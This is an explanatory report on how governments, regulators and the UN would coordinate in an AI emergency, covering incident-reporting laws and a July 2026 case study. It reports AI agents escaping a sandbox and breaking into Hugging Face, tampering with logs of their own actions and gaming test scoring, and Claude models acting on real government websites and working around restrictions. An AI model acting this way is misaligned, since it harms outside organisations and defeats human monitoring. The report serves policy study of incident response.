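# Government and International Coordination in an AI Emergency

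## What counts as an AI emergency and who would have to act

If an artificial intelligence (AI) system caused serious harm across borders, or was about to, governments, oversight bodies and the United Nations (UN) would have to coordinate their response. Oversight bodies here are public institutions responsible for judging the safety of AI systems, whether they advise, inspect or give orders. No international body has authority over AI emergencies. States and the UN have general powers acquired for other purposes, and a few jurisdictions have passed AI laws that address serious incidents. Other arrangements for coordination are still proposals, many of them borrowed from nuclear safety, pandemic planning and cyber defence.

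### Incidents, emergencies and loss of control

The basic unit is the AI incident, an event in which an AI system causes harm or acts in a way that could have caused it. Some official definitions include only events that caused harm. *Name it to tame it*, from the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), an intergovernmental body of mostly wealthy countries, uses "incident" for events that led to actual harm and "hazard" for events that could plausibly lead to it. The AI Incident Database, a public archive, also counts near misses as incidents.

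Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues (2026), in *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance*, compared these definitions with the legal ones and found that the legal ones mostly require damage to have occurred. Under the EU's AI Act, a "serious incident" requires a death, serious harm to health, property or the environment, a breach of fundamental rights, or a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure. California's SB 53, which governs frontier models (the most capable models at a given time), also covers a model that uses deception to evade its developer's monitoring outside a test, if this materially raises the risk of catastrophe. Gomez, Harré and colleagues (2026), in *Stress-testing AI incident escalation*, identified that clause as the only trigger in either law that clearly applies without confirmed harm. The broader definition is more useful for emergency planning,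 because a model that has copied itself to rented servers may not have hurt anybody yet, and waiting until it does probably means missing the easiest chance to stop it.

An AI emergency is an AI incident so serious and fast-moving that ordinary regulation cannot deal with it in time. Time matters as much as damage. A chatbot that gives bad medical advice for a year may do more harm than a one-day failure of a hospital network, but a regulator has time to investigate the chatbot. Where the line falls is unsettled. *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents* (Somani, Friedman and colleagues, 2025), a study for the research institute RAND, found no clear threshold at which a loss of control incident should set off an emergency response.

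Loss of control occurs when an AI system acts outside human direction and people cannot readily stop or correct it. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, the work of more than 100 experts, uses a stricter definition, under which regaining control must be extremely costly or impossible. The experts disagree about how likely such a loss of control is. Some find outcomes as bad as human extinction plausible, while others expect that AI will never have the necessary abilities or that monitoring will detect the danger before control is lost.

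Gruetzemacher (2026), in *AI Loss of Control Incident Management*, distinguishes adversarial from accidental loss of control. In the adversarial kind, a system works to undermine the people overseeing it. Because it adapts to countermeasures, responders would have to escalate step by step. The accidental kind comes from how systems interact, as when many automated agents act on one another faster than anyone can intervene, and it stops once a person or an automatic switch disconnects them.

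### Three kinds of emergency

In *Breaking the deadlock on AI governance*, a paper for the London policy institute Chatham House, Wilkinson, Krasodomski and colleagues (2026) sort possible crises into malicious use, malfunction and systemic risk. For a crisis manager, these categories are useful if they show whom to contact first.

In a misuse emergency, the AI system does what someone asks, and the danger comes from the person asking. Carey (2026), in *GAO*, reported that four major chatbots generated plans for mass-casualty attacks and attacks on the power grid in tests by the US Government Accountability Office, Congress's auditor. An attacker would still have a good deal to do to carry out such a plan. If an attack succeeded, police, health agencies and cyber defenders would respond much as they would to the same attack planned without AI, but they would also have to find out whether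 the model was helping anyone else.

An AI system can also act outside its instructions without anyone intending harm. *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance* (Hoefer, 2026) describes a small example. The AI company Anthropic was testing a model on a practice copy of a US government form. When the copy failed to load, the model found the real form on a live State Department website and filed 20 incomplete visa applications there across May and August 2026. The department processed none of them. The July 2026 incident involving OpenAI and Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, was of the same general kind. In the extreme case, loss of control, the developer may be the only party that understands what is happening.

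The third kind of emergency is the failure of a system that many services depend on. Wilkinson and colleagues imagine the major AI providers all failing at once, taking down banking, healthcare and food distribution. A similar failure happened without AI in July 2024, when a faulty software update from the security company CrowdStrike grounded flights and disrupted hospitals and banks around the world. Infrastructure operators would lead the repair. One kind of emergency can also lead to another, since a cyberattack can start a market panic and a breakdown can give attackers an opening.

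Governments are probably better prepared for some AI emergencies than for others. Mengesha, Collins and colleagues (2026), in *Capability-Based Planning for AI Crisis Preparedness*, listed capabilities a government might need and rated some of them against crisis scenarios. Existing agencies could supply several of the capabilities at short notice for biological and cyber scenarios, but mostly could not for loss of control. Some loss-of-control scenarios needed 12 of the 13 rated capabilities and had no substitute for any of them, so a single gap would defeat the response. The evidence is limited because the team rated only 13 of 65 capabilities, rated each at most twice and did the rating itself, and it treats the results as tentative. The pattern is still plausible, because states have practised for epidemics and hacking but never for a runaway model.

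### Who would have to act

Developers have the most direct control over their models. *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025) describes how a company can restrict or revoke access to a model and call in outside experts to help patch it. Google restricted access on a small scale in February 2024, when it paused its Gemini model's generation of images of people. Restricting access works while the model runs on servers the company controls, but nobody can recall a model once other people have copies of its weights, the numbers that make it up.

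AI institutes, such as the UK AI Security Institute and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation, are government bodies that test advanced models. They can tell a government what a model can do and whether a company's account of an incident makes sense. Regulators enforce rules, as the European Commission does for general-purpose models under the AI Act. In California, companies report critical safety incidents to the state's Office of Emergency Services.

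National crisis centres coordinate government departments when an event is too large for one to handle, but few include AI in their plans. An article in The Strategist, the commentary site of the Australian Strategic Policy Institute, argues that Australia needs a plan that settles in advance "who can authorise what" and that the national emergency agency should rehearse it. In the United States, the White House created a Super Intelligence Force in October 2026, and Hoefer reports that it told developers to disclose incidents immediately. It then put Emil Michael, a senior defence official, in charge of designing the disclosure process.

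Three United Nations organs matter in an AI emergency, and the Charter gave them their roles long before AI was an issue. The Secretary-General can bring a threat to international peace to the Security Council's attention and offer to mediate, but cannot order a state or a company to do anything. The Security Council, which has 15 members, is the only one of the three that can bind states, provided none of its five permanent members vetoes the decision. The General Assembly, where every member state has a vote, can debate and make recommendations. It has also set up a scientific panel on AI and a yearly dialogue on AI governance, but neither is set up to respond to emergencies.

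Some international bodies are newer still. The World Internet Conference's *Frontier AI Safety and Governance* (2026) lists a network of national institutes that tests models jointly and the World AI Cooperation Organization, which 29 countries founded in Shanghai in July 2026. Chatham House suggests that the UN's Office for Digital and Emerging Technologies could write protocols for cross-border incidents, and that the Financial Stability Board, which coordinates financial regulators, could extend its crisis arrangements to shocks involving AI.

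### Adviser, inspector or decision-maker

How much an oversight body could contribute depends on which of three models it follows. The first is an adviser, which tests systems and tells others what it finds, as the British and American institutes do. An adviser is quick to set up, and companies may speak more freely to a body that cannot punish them, but its access to information is limited. Wilkinson and colleagues note that public agencies largely depend on what developers report or on voluntary agreements. A company in the middle of a crisis has reasons to say little.

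*AI Emergency Preparedness* (Wasil, Smith and colleagues, 2024) proposed placing government auditors inside AI companies, as nuclear regulators station resident inspectors at power plants. The auditors would then know the staff and systems before anything went wrong. This remains a proposal for AI. The closest existing body is the European Commission, which has been able to evaluate general-purpose models itself since August 2026.

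A decision-maker can order a company to act. The Commission also partly fits this role because it can restrict a model's access to the EU market and fine the provider, but lawmakers designed those powers to enforce market rules, and no one has tested them in a fast-moving emergency. Wilkinson and colleagues want governments to go further and give AI institutes formal crisis mandates, with predefined triggers and democratic accountability. Proposals for emergency shutdown powers appeared in California and in Congress in November 2026. None had become law by November 23, according to Bureau of AI's *Emergency AI Powers Need Clear, Testable Triggers*, a post on a risk-management blog.

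The argument for having a decision-maker is that it allows a faster response. But a wrong order could shut down services that hospitals or banks rely on, and it is far from clear that technical specialists should carry that responsibility. One option is for the specialists to judge the danger and an elected government to give the order. This takes longer, and it works only if the ministers have met the specialists before.

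### Why AI is hard on a crisis manager

The difference people usually mention first is speed. Gruetzemacher warns that some kinds of loss of control could happen faster than people can make decisions, and so recommends automatic circuit-breakers for accidental cases, like those that halt trading in a falling stock market. The Institute for Security and Technology's *AI Loss of Control Risk* predicts that loss of control will emerge gradually in most cases. Both could be right, since a problem can build for months and then become visible in an hour. Good monitoring would help if the problem developed slowly, but if it came suddenly, responders would have only the measures authorised in advance.

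Attribution, or establishing which system, company or state was behind an event, may take longer than the event itself. The first signs could look like an ordinary outage or hack. Sidhu and colleagues point out that the evidence is scattered among developers, cloud companies and the businesses that build on a model, so no single party sees all of it. They cite a study of generative AI cloud services in which people, rather than automated monitors, reported 38.3% of incidents.

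Private companies hold most of the systems and the knowledge of how they work. The gap in resources between these companies and governments is large. Britain gave its institute £100 million over two years at its founding in 2023, which Wilkinson and colleagues estimate is less than major laboratories spend in a week. The state usually has its own engineers or doctors to call on in a flood or an epidemic, but in an AI emergency it might have to ask the company whose product caused the trouble to explain what was happening.

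A few cloud companies, including Amazon, Google and Microsoft, run the data centres that AI models and many other services depend on. Gruetzemacher's containment measures target what a runaway system needs to keep operating, such as data centres, networks and, at the extreme, electricity, which people also need. The infrastructure may also be in another country, outside the control of the government whose country is being harmed.

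### Prevention and response

Several recent studies conclude that AI governance has concentrated on preventing accidents and neglected how to respond to them. In *The Coordination Gap in Frontier AI Safety Policies*, Mengesha examined the safety policies of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind. The policies contain firm internal triggers and promises to withhold a model that lacks safeguards, but little about how a company would work with governments, cloud providers or rivals after an accident. Nuclear safety and pandemic control assign such duties in advance. Mengesha attributes the gap to economic incentives, because a company that prepares bears the cost while everyone benefits. Mengesha bases this argument on a reading of the documents and does not quantify it. Gruetzemacher makes a similar point about the research literature, where the work most directly on managing loss of control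 is only about a year old.

The closest thing to a measurement is the Beijing-based World Internet Conference's assessment of 24 countries on 22 indicators, which used public information up to August 2026. Fewer than 30% had relatively stable arrangements for reporting incidents and sharing near misses, and emergency response and cross-border exercises also lagged. Countries did best at setting up institutions, but they were also weak at technical evaluation and checking compliance, which are the tools of prevention. The figures therefore support the claim that response is underdeveloped, but give much less support to the idea that prevention is in good shape.

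Mengesha accepts that prevention still comes first where human survival is at stake, and argues only that additional effort may do more good if it goes into response. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) assumes that frontier AI will cause some incidents even with safeguards in place. A harder objection to putting more effort into response is that the *International AI Safety Report 2026* found little evidence on how well measures to help societies absorb and recover from AI-related shocks work.

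In October 2026, three US agencies published voluntary practices for preparing for and responding to AI incidents, and California, New York and the EU now require companies to report some incidents. The Future Society, an AI policy nonprofit, argues that reporting an incident is not the same as responding to it, and says no US federal plan covers what happens when a system crosses a dangerous capability threshold.

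### The tasks of a response

Gruetzemacher's technical sequence runs from detection through verification, containment and removal of the threat to recovery. With the work of governments added, the order is roughly this, though several steps would overlap:

1. A developer, cloud company, user or agency notices that something is wrong.
2. Technical staff check whether an AI system is involved, and which one.
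3. The company notifies a government.
4. Officials judge how serious the incident is and whether to treat it as an emergency.
5. An authority with the legal power to do so orders companies to restrict or shut down systems.
6. Operators cut the system off from the computers and networks it is using.
7. AI institutes and governments share what they have learned.
8. The affected government warns other states, including rivals who might mistake the event for an attack.
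9. A state or the Secretary-General takes the matter to the Security Council if it threatens international peace.
10. Civilian authorities ask for military support if their own resources run out, and keep control of it.
11. Responders remove the threat before anyone lifts the restrictions, since it could otherwise start again.
12. Operators restore services, and investigators establish what happened.

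## Reporting an AI incident to governments

Governments usually learn of an AI incident from the company whose system was involved. California, New York, Illinois and the European Union legally require developers to report some incidents. *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), a study from the American Enterprise Institute, compares the three state laws. All four laws set a trigger (the kind of event a company must report), a recipient, a deadline and a penalty. Most public argument is about deadlines, but in the best-documented incident so far, in July 2026, California officials concluded that the trigger had not been met, so the deadline did not apply.

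### Who must report, to whom and how fast

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), or SB 53, took effect on 1 January 2026. It applies to companies that have trained a model with more than 10^26 computing operations. They must report a "critical safety incident" to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it. Four kinds of event qualify:

- Someone gains unauthorised access to a model's weights, or alters or steals them, and death or injury results.
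- A catastrophic risk materialises and causes harm.
- A developer loses control of a model, and this causes death or injury.
- A model deceives its developer to get round controls or monitoring, in a way that shows a materially increased catastrophic risk. This does not count if it happens in a test designed to produce that behaviour.

A catastrophic risk means a foreseeable and material risk that a single incident will kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or do over $1 billion of damage. According to a California Assembly analysis, amendments to the bill limited some categories of incident to those that actually cause harm and cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million.

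If a critical safety incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, the developer has 24 hours to tell a suitable authority, such as the police. That authority need not be the Office of Emergency Services, so the most urgent warning could go to an agency that has never dealt with an AI company. The ordinary report is short, and the developer can amend it later. It includes the date of the incident, the reasons it qualifies, a plain description and whether the company was using the model internally. Members of the public can also file reports, but the office has to review only those from developers.

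SB 53 also requires large developers to give the state some information before an incident occurs. Every three months, or on another reasonable schedule they choose, they must send Cal OES a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use of their models, according to the office's *California Cybersecurity Integration Center* page.

New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. The version that legislators passed in 2025 would have required developers to report a model acting on its own in a way that showed an increased risk of critical harm. Amendments agreed with the governor largely replaced this requirement with California's wording, but kept a 72-hour reporting deadline, which is shorter than California's.

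The EU's AI Act requires providers of the most powerful general-purpose models to report serious incidents "without undue delay" but does not specify a number of days. The code of practice, a voluntary document that companies can follow to show that they comply, sets different deadlines for different harms. Unlike the American laws, it expressly lists serious cybersecurity breaches. OpenAI and Anthropic have both signed the code.

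| | California, SB 53 | New York, RAISE Act | EU AI Act and code of practice |
|---|---|---|---|
| In force | 1 January 2026 | 1 January 2027 | Duties since August 2025, fines since August 2026 |
| Trigger | Death, injury or catastrophic harm, or dangerous deception of the developer | Largely the same as California's | Death, serious harm to health, property or the environment, breach of fundamental rights, or serious disruption of critical infrastructure; the code adds serious cybersecurity breaches |
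| Recipient | Office of Emergency Services; a suitable authority if lives are at imminent risk | A new office in the Department of Financial Services | The Commission's AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities |
| Deadline | 15 days from discovery; 24 hours if lives are at imminent risk | 72 hours after the developer concludes, or has good reason to believe, that an incident occurred | Under the code, 2 days for critical infrastructure, 5 for a cybersecurity breach, 10 for a death and 15 for other serious harm, from when the provider learns its model was involved |
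| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |

The American penalties are small for the companies they cover. The law firm O'Melveny notes that California's penalty applies to large developers, which the statute defines as having revenues above $500 million a year. A $1 million fine is therefore less than 0.2% of such a company's annual revenue. A company that wanted to hide an incident would probably worry more about publicity or a lawsuit than about the fine.

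Federal pre-emption, in which national law displaces state law, has not removed these duties. In December 2025 President Trump signed an executive order aimed at state AI laws, and the Governor of California's *Trump’s AI executive order advances corruption, not innovation* (2025) called the order a threat to those laws. An executive order alone cannot repeal a state statute. Congress had not passed a comprehensive AI law by September 2026, and in November California was proposing to extend SB 53. The California Legislature has also prepared for a federal system by letting the Office of Emergency Services recognise federal reporting rules at least as strict as the state's own. The nearest federal equivalent is the White House's October instruction that developers disclose incidents immediately, which is not a statute.

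### The July 2026 incident

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing for hacking ability escaped their isolated test environment and broke into Hugging Face's systems. Most of the dates below come from the technical report OpenAI published on 26 August.

| Date | Event | Who knew |
|---|---|---|
| 27 June | An alert leads OpenAI's staff to unusual activity by agents in a test. They advise that the test need not stop. | Staff on call at OpenAI |
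| 5 July | After a second alert, staff find that agents have taken over an internal service, and shut it down. | OpenAI and, from 6 July, the maker of the software |
| 7 July | The tests resume. | OpenAI |
| 8–9 July | Agents reach the public internet. | Nobody at OpenAI notices |
| 11–13 July | Agents break into Hugging Face, which detects and stops them. | Hugging Face |
| 16 July | Hugging Face announces that an autonomous AI agent system has attacked it. | The public |
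| 17 July | OpenAI contacts Hugging Face as a customer, to ask whether its own data is affected. | Neither company knows of the link |
| 19–20 July | A third alert leads OpenAI to evidence connecting its agents to the attack. It tells Hugging Face on 20 July. | Both companies |
| 21 July | OpenAI announces that its models were responsible. | The public |
| 23 July | The White House says it is monitoring the incident. | Federal government |

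Accounts differ slightly on when the attack began. *Hugging Face drops in-depth hack report, while OpenAI gives us 7 bullets* (Forlini, 2026) dates it from 9 July, when agents were already online and preparing. OpenAI dates the compromise of Hugging Face's main systems to 11 July. Counting from 11 July, OpenAI took nine days to find out what its agents were doing, including seven days after the attack had ended. It told the public a day later.

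What the federal government knew is much less clear. Paganini (2026), summarising a Reuters investigation, wrote that the FBI had been alerted before OpenAI noticed anything. OpenAI replied that the Reuters article contained several inaccuracies but did not say which. Forlini could not establish whether or when Hugging Face had contacted the FBI, which declined to comment. According to KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law*, an OpenAI spokesperson told Bloomberg, without giving dates, that the company had communicated with law enforcement and other authorities. If Reuters was right, the FBI knew there had been an attack before the company responsible did, but probably did not know where it came from.

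*White House monitoring after OpenAI models escaped containment* (Revell, 2026) made the White House's interest public two days after OpenAI's announcement and ten days after the attack ended.

### Testing the incident against the laws

At a legislative hearing on 10 August, Jonathan Snow, a deputy director at California's Office of Emergency Services, said that the hack "did not meet the threshold" for a report under SB 53, according to Mission Local, a San Francisco news site. This is clearly right for three of the four triggers, since nobody was hurt and there is no sign of damage approaching $1 billion.

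The deception trigger is harder to dismiss. The law's exclusion for safety evaluations applies only to this trigger and covers only tests designed to produce deception. OpenAI designed this test to measure hacking, so KQED's report that the law expressly excludes this kind of evaluation is too broad. The agents also did things that look deceptive. METR and Redwood Research, two research organisations that reviewed the incident at OpenAI's request, found that agents worked on tampering with the logs of their own actions (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*). But the agents were mainly trying to fool the test's automatic scoring, which may not amount to deceiving the developer to escape its monitoring. The state would also have to show that the episode demonstrated a materially higher risk of catastrophe. A lawyer could argue it either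 way, and the company makes the first judgement about whether to report.

New York's law was not yet in force, and it would probably have led to the same result, because its triggers are close to California's. The EU's code fits better, since a cyberattack by a company's own models is the sort of breach it lists. But the AI Act exempts research and testing on a model before its release. The agent that did most of the damage ran on an internal prototype, while others ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI released that month. The scope of the exemption is one of the questions behind the Commission's later inquiries. In any case, the Commission could not have fined anyone in July, because its power to do so began on 2 August.

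If every trigger had been met, though, the deadlines would have depended on when the reporting period began. The obvious start date is 20 July, when OpenAI linked its agents to the attack. A stricter reading would start the period on 5 July, when staff found that agents had taken over an internal service.

| Rule | Last lawful day, counting from 5 July | Last lawful day, counting from 20 July |
|---|---|---|
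| New York, 72 hours | 8 July | 23 July |
| EU code, 5 days | 10 July | 25 July |
| California, 15 days | 20 July | 4 August |

None of these deadlines, counted from 20 July, would have helped contain the attack. A report to California on 4 August would have arrived 22 days after the intrusion ended and two weeks after OpenAI's announcement. OpenAI had also shut down the last known copy of the models involved six days earlier. Even New York's deadline would have fallen two days after the announcement. Shorter deadlines would not have helped either, because nearly all of the delay came before the company understood what had happened.

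In the other column, a report made by 8 July would have reached a government on the day the agents first got online, and one made by 10 July would still have arrived a day before the break-in at Hugging Face began. California's 15-day deadline would have fallen a week after the break-in ended. But on 5 July the agents had harmed only OpenAI's own systems, and these laws mostly don't cover such near misses.

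An earlier report might not have changed anything. OpenAI says the people leading its incident response did not understand at the time how significant the agents' communication with one another was, and a state office with less information might have done no better. But the company restarted the tests on 7 July, and a government specialist who knew that agents had just seized control of an internal service could have asked it to wait, or at least asked what had changed.

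SB 53 does not define what "discovering" an incident means. On about 26 May, an internal team at OpenAI saw agents using the internet without permission, and on 27 June staff on call saw related activity, but the company did not recognise the danger either time. If discovery requires senior people to understand what happened, a company with poor monitoring gets more time to report than one with good monitoring. New York's wording partly addresses this problem by starting the reporting period when there is good reason to believe that an incident occurred. A regulator could go further and start it at the first alert that staff investigated, though companies might then investigate fewer alerts.

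### What California proposes to change

OpenAI had opposed SB 53 but asked California in August to strengthen it, according to *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack* (Constantin, 2026). On 18 September Governor Gavin Newsom ordered state agencies to recommend changes. According to *Newsom orders new AI safety rules for state agencies* (Kuang, 2026), they were to consider requiring companies to report "a range of loss-of-control incidents", including hacks like the one in July.

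The resulting recommendations appeared on 18 November. The Governor of California's *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026) lists expanded incident reporting and independent testing among them. They are still proposals, but Governor-elect Xavier Becerra has promised to move quickly on legislation after taking office in January, according to Newsroom America's *Newsom's AI Safety Recommendations Draw Backing as Becerra Pledges January Action* (2026).

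A wider trigger could produce too many reports. Large developers run many tests at once, and models often misbehave in small ways, so the important incidents would be hard to find if every one were reported. The Office of Emergency Services told Mission Local that SB 53 was never meant to make every cybersecurity incident at an AI company reportable. A workable rule would require a report whenever a model gains unauthorised access to a system outside the company. That rule would have covered the Hugging Face incident, and nobody would have to estimate the chance of a catastrophe to apply it. It would have missed the warning of 5 July unless the state also required reports when a model takes control of the systems meant to contain it.

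The state would also need people who can read the reports. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi and colleagues, 2026), a Carnegie Endowment study on implementing SB 53, identifies how to sort incident information as one of the early choices that will shape how California manages AI risks for years.

A government that receives no report has to rely on what the company chooses to publish. Most of what the public knows about what happened in July comes from OpenAI, METR and Redwood Research. Mission Local reports that the researchers agreed not to examine how effective the company's safeguards were, or how well it investigated and fixed the problem. A regulator would ask those questions first. California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, has announced an investigation, which may answer some of them. At the August hearing, Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan said it was unclear whether any company was complying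 with SB 53.

### Incidents that came out months later

The July attack became public quickly because the victim noticed it. Disclosure has taken much longer when nobody outside the company noticed. In September, Reuters reported that OpenAI agents had taken over a German website in May, according to Mission Local. Anthropic and Meta also disclosed cases in which their systems had got into other organisations' networks. SB 53 covered none of these incidents.

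On 9 October Anthropic published *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use*, which described actions its Claude models had taken on real websites, including some run by US government agencies. In one example, Claude filed visa applications with the State Department. In most cases Claude had worked around a restriction instead of stopping. Anthropic called the impact minimal but suspended live internet access for all its internal evaluations.

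In one case in July, a small model, Claude Haiku 4.5, submitted a false tip to a Philadelphia police website about unsolved murders. The tip was treated as spam, so it seems to have done no damage. Anthropic took about two months to detect and report it, and Fortune reported that the police called this delay "unacceptable". California's limit for reporting is 15 days from discovery. The delay would probably have been lawful even if the law had covered false tips, because most of the two months could have passed before Anthropic discovered the tip.

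SB 53 requires developers to report to the state, but its reporting duty doesn't oblige them to warn the organisation their model has interfered with. As the Philadelphia case shows, a police force needs to know quickly that a tip is false, whether or not the event counts as a critical safety incident. OpenAI voluntarily told Hugging Face on the day it found the link.

American reporting laws leave a wider gap for foreign governments. On 23 September, 64 days after OpenAI's announcement about Hugging Face, Australia's prime minister made public an incident involving a government health database. Officials may have known earlier, and a government may have sound reasons to secure a database before talking about it. But Australia could not have relied on the American laws to warn it. Reports under those laws go to state offices in California and New York, and no treaty obliges those offices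 or the federal government to pass a warning on. The EU's system has a similar limit, since its reports go to the AI Office and to authorities in member states.

### The nuclear precedent

Nuclear safety also lacked a global treaty on reporting accidents until 1986. Reactor 4 at Chernobyl exploded early on 26 April that year, and the Soviet Union did not tell its neighbours. On the morning of 28 April, workers at a Swedish power plant found radioactive contamination that had not come from their own reactor. The Soviet government made a brief announcement that evening, about 68 hours after the explosion. States negotiated the Convention on Early Notification of a Nuclear Accident over the summer and adopted it on 26 September. It entered into force a month later.

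The convention applies when an accident releases radioactive material, or is likely to, and the release has crossed or may cross a border and could affect another state's safety. The state where the accident happens must "forthwith" notify the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) and, either directly or through the IAEA, the countries that may be affected. It must give the time, place and nature of the accident, then promptly share whatever it knows that would help others limit the consequences, with updates as the situation develops. Each party names a contact point that is available at all hours.

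Several of the convention's features would suit AI incidents. It covers accidents that may cause harm abroad, so a government need not wait for the harm to occur. The first notice can be incomplete. The state must report even if a private company runs the plant, which gives the state a reason to require prompt reports from its companies. The requirement to notify "forthwith" is also stricter than any of the AI deadlines in ordinary cases. New York's 72-hour deadline is slightly longer than the Soviet Union took to disclose the accident that led to the convention.

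AI incidents can be harder to trace than nuclear accidents. Other countries' instruments can detect radiation from a nuclear accident, as Sweden's did, so the government responsible has less reason to conceal it. A hacked organisation may notice the intrusion but be unable to tell whose system was responsible. Hugging Face knew within days that an AI agent had attacked it, but learned that the agent was OpenAI's only when OpenAI got in touch. A nuclear accident also has a location, whereas an AI model might run in one country, belong to a company in a second and do harm in a third. An AI convention would have to specify which country must give the warning. The simplest rule would be to require a warning from any state that learns of the danger, though several governments might then send conflicting accounts.

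The convention is also weaker than it looks, because it contains no penalties and lets the state that had the accident decide whether the release could matter to other states. Reporting accidents involving nuclear weapons is voluntary. Governments would probably want a similar exception for military AI, which could exclude some of the incidents that other countries would most like to hear about. AI also has no equivalent of the IAEA, which has technical staff and an established role in passing on warnings. Rival governments might not use such a system even if it existed, and any channel between the United States and China would have to deal with that problem.

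### Early reports and accurate reports

An early report will often be wrong. On 21 July OpenAI (2026) said that its models had broken into Hugging Face to obtain the solutions to the test. METR and Redwood Research concluded in August that the agents could already produce the answers, and were mainly trying to learn how the scoring worked so that they could trick it. Hugging Face also had to correct its account to make clear that attackers had not compromised the infrastructure of Modal, another technology company. Such a mistake can hurt a business that did nothing wrong, and in an incident involving two hostile states, a mistaken first report about who was responsible could be far more dangerous.

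Companies have other reasons to delay reporting. Lawyers may worry that an early statement will become evidence in court, and writing reports takes engineers away from fixing the problem. Publishing details of a vulnerability before anyone has fixed it can also help other attackers.

In July, however, an incomplete report was useful. Hugging Face said on 16 July that an AI agent had attacked it, but could not say whose agent it was. OpenAI contacted Hugging Face the next day, and by 20 July the two companies had compared evidence and found the connection. If Hugging Face had waited until it could name the attacker, OpenAI might have taken longer to recognise its own part. The early accounts contained errors about motives and the exact list of victims, but these would not have changed the first steps, which were to stop the tests and warn the affected organisations.

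A government office that received early reports from both companies might have connected them sooner. OpenAI knew on 5 July that agents had seized an internal service during a hacking test, and Hugging Face knew by 13 July that something was attacking it, but neither had the other's information. This is speculative, since it assumes the office would have had staff who could recognise the pattern, but a public body can match reports from separate companies, which no single company can do.

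Governments should require two reports. The company would file the first within a day or so of reasonably suspecting an incident, stating what it has seen, what it has stopped and what it does not yet know. It would file the second weeks later, with a proper account of the causes. The EU's code already works roughly like this, with an initial report, updates at least every four weeks while the incident continues and a final report within 60 days of its resolution. California could adapt its system easily, because its form requires so little information and developers can already amend what they file. SB 53 bans misleading claims about catastrophic risk but exempts statements that were made in good faith and were reasonable at the time. The same protection should cover a first report that turns out to be mistaken.

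Early reporting would produce false alarms. An office that receives ten early warnings for every real danger could become careless, or could order a harmless system to shut down. It can reduce these risks by keeping first reports confidential, responding to them with questions, and using a separate assessment of severity to decide whether there is an emergency. SB 53 already exempts incident reports from public records requests. Under those conditions, a company that reports early and turns out to be wrong loses a few hours of staff time, which is little compared with the nine days that passed in July before OpenAI knew what its agents had done.

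## Deciding that an incident is an emergency

After a government receives a report of an AI incident, officials have to decide whether ordinary regulators can deal with it or it is an emergency. They need evidence of what is happening, a threshold to compare it with, and somebody with the authority to declare an emergency. China has severity levels for AI incidents, and researchers have proposed criteria for other countries. Health and nuclear officials have made similar decisions for decades.

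### China's four levels

In September 2025 TC260, China's cybersecurity standards committee, issued a guide to emergencies involving generative AI services. The guide's ten categories of incident include content security breaches, data leaks and cyberattacks, according to MLex's *China issues emergency-response guidelines for AI-service security incidents* (2025). Severity depends on the importance of the affected services and data, the losses to the business and the harm to society. The December 2024 draft had four severity levels: particularly severe, severe, moderate and general, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Opened consultation on TC260 guide on generated artificial intelligence service security emergency*.

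The final guide divides the response into four phases, which Digital Policy Alert's *National Cybersecurity Standardisation Technical Committee adopted guide on generated AI service security* summarises:

1. **Preparedness.** The provider writes plans for each category and level of incident, sets up a response team and runs drills.
2. **Monitoring and early warning.** Staff analyse data from the service and set automatic alerts.
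3. **Response.** The team assesses the incident, activates the matching plan, investigates, fixes the problem and tests the service.
4. **Review and improvement.** The provider evaluates what happened and runs simulations.

Providers should report incidents at level 3 and above immediately and the rest routinely. If level 1 is the most severe, as in China's other emergency plans, providers can report only the least severe level routinely.

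China's general rules on cyber incidents have numerical thresholds. According to Mayer Brown's *China's Cybersecurity Incident Reporting Measures Come Into Effect* (2025), an incident reaches the top level if it stops a piece of critical infrastructure for six hours, loses the personal information of over 100 million people or directly costs over 100 million yuan (about $14 million). Officials can check such figures quickly, but a model that had escaped and not yet damaged anything would meet none of these thresholds.

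China's national emergency plan of February 2025, published in Xinhua's *中共中央 国务院印发《国家突发事件总体应急预案》*, assigns command according to an event's severity. County governments normally command the response to events at the lowest of four levels, city governments the second-lowest, and provincial governments the top two. The Communist Party's central leadership and the State Council, the country's cabinet, decide how to handle the most severe events and can create a national command. To deal with uncertainty, the plan says local officials must immediately report anything that could grow into an event at the top two levels, whatever its current level, and must raise the response level "decisively" for extreme events that are improbable but very dangerous.

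The plan also separates warnings from responses. According to CGTN (2025), a Chinese state broadcaster, warnings range from blue up to red and let local governments close areas or stop public activities before anything has happened. Similar warnings for AI would let officials act on a credible danger without having to claim a disaster had begun.

It is less clear whether the plan covers AI emergencies. Open Forum's *Australia needs an AI crisis plan*, reprinted from The Strategist, says the plan lists AI security with earthquakes and cyberattacks as a potential national disaster. The plan itself lists AI safety among the things officials should monitor, but not among the types of emergency. Those types do include cyber, data and information security events, which the Cyberspace Administration coordinates, so officials would probably treat an AI incident as one of those. The Australian article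 gives a good reason to avoid this. A chatbot that coaches someone through making a biological weapon has not breached the confidentiality, integrity or availability of any computer system, so classifying the case as a cyber incident would put the wrong department in charge.

China's approach may spread through the International Telecommunication Union (ITU), the UN's telecoms agency. Four Chinese companies and a South Korean university support a draft ITU standard, *Guidelines for security incident management of generative artificial intelligence services*, which the ITU expects to finish in December 2027.

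### Criteria for international escalation

The AI Governance Taskforce at Arcadia Impact, a British research organisation, designed criteria for deciding when an AI incident needs an international response. The possible results are to escalate it for international coordination, to send an alert so that others can share information or offer help, or to discard it. Gomez and colleagues arrange the eight criteria in sequence:

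1. Was AI a cause? If not, discard the incident.
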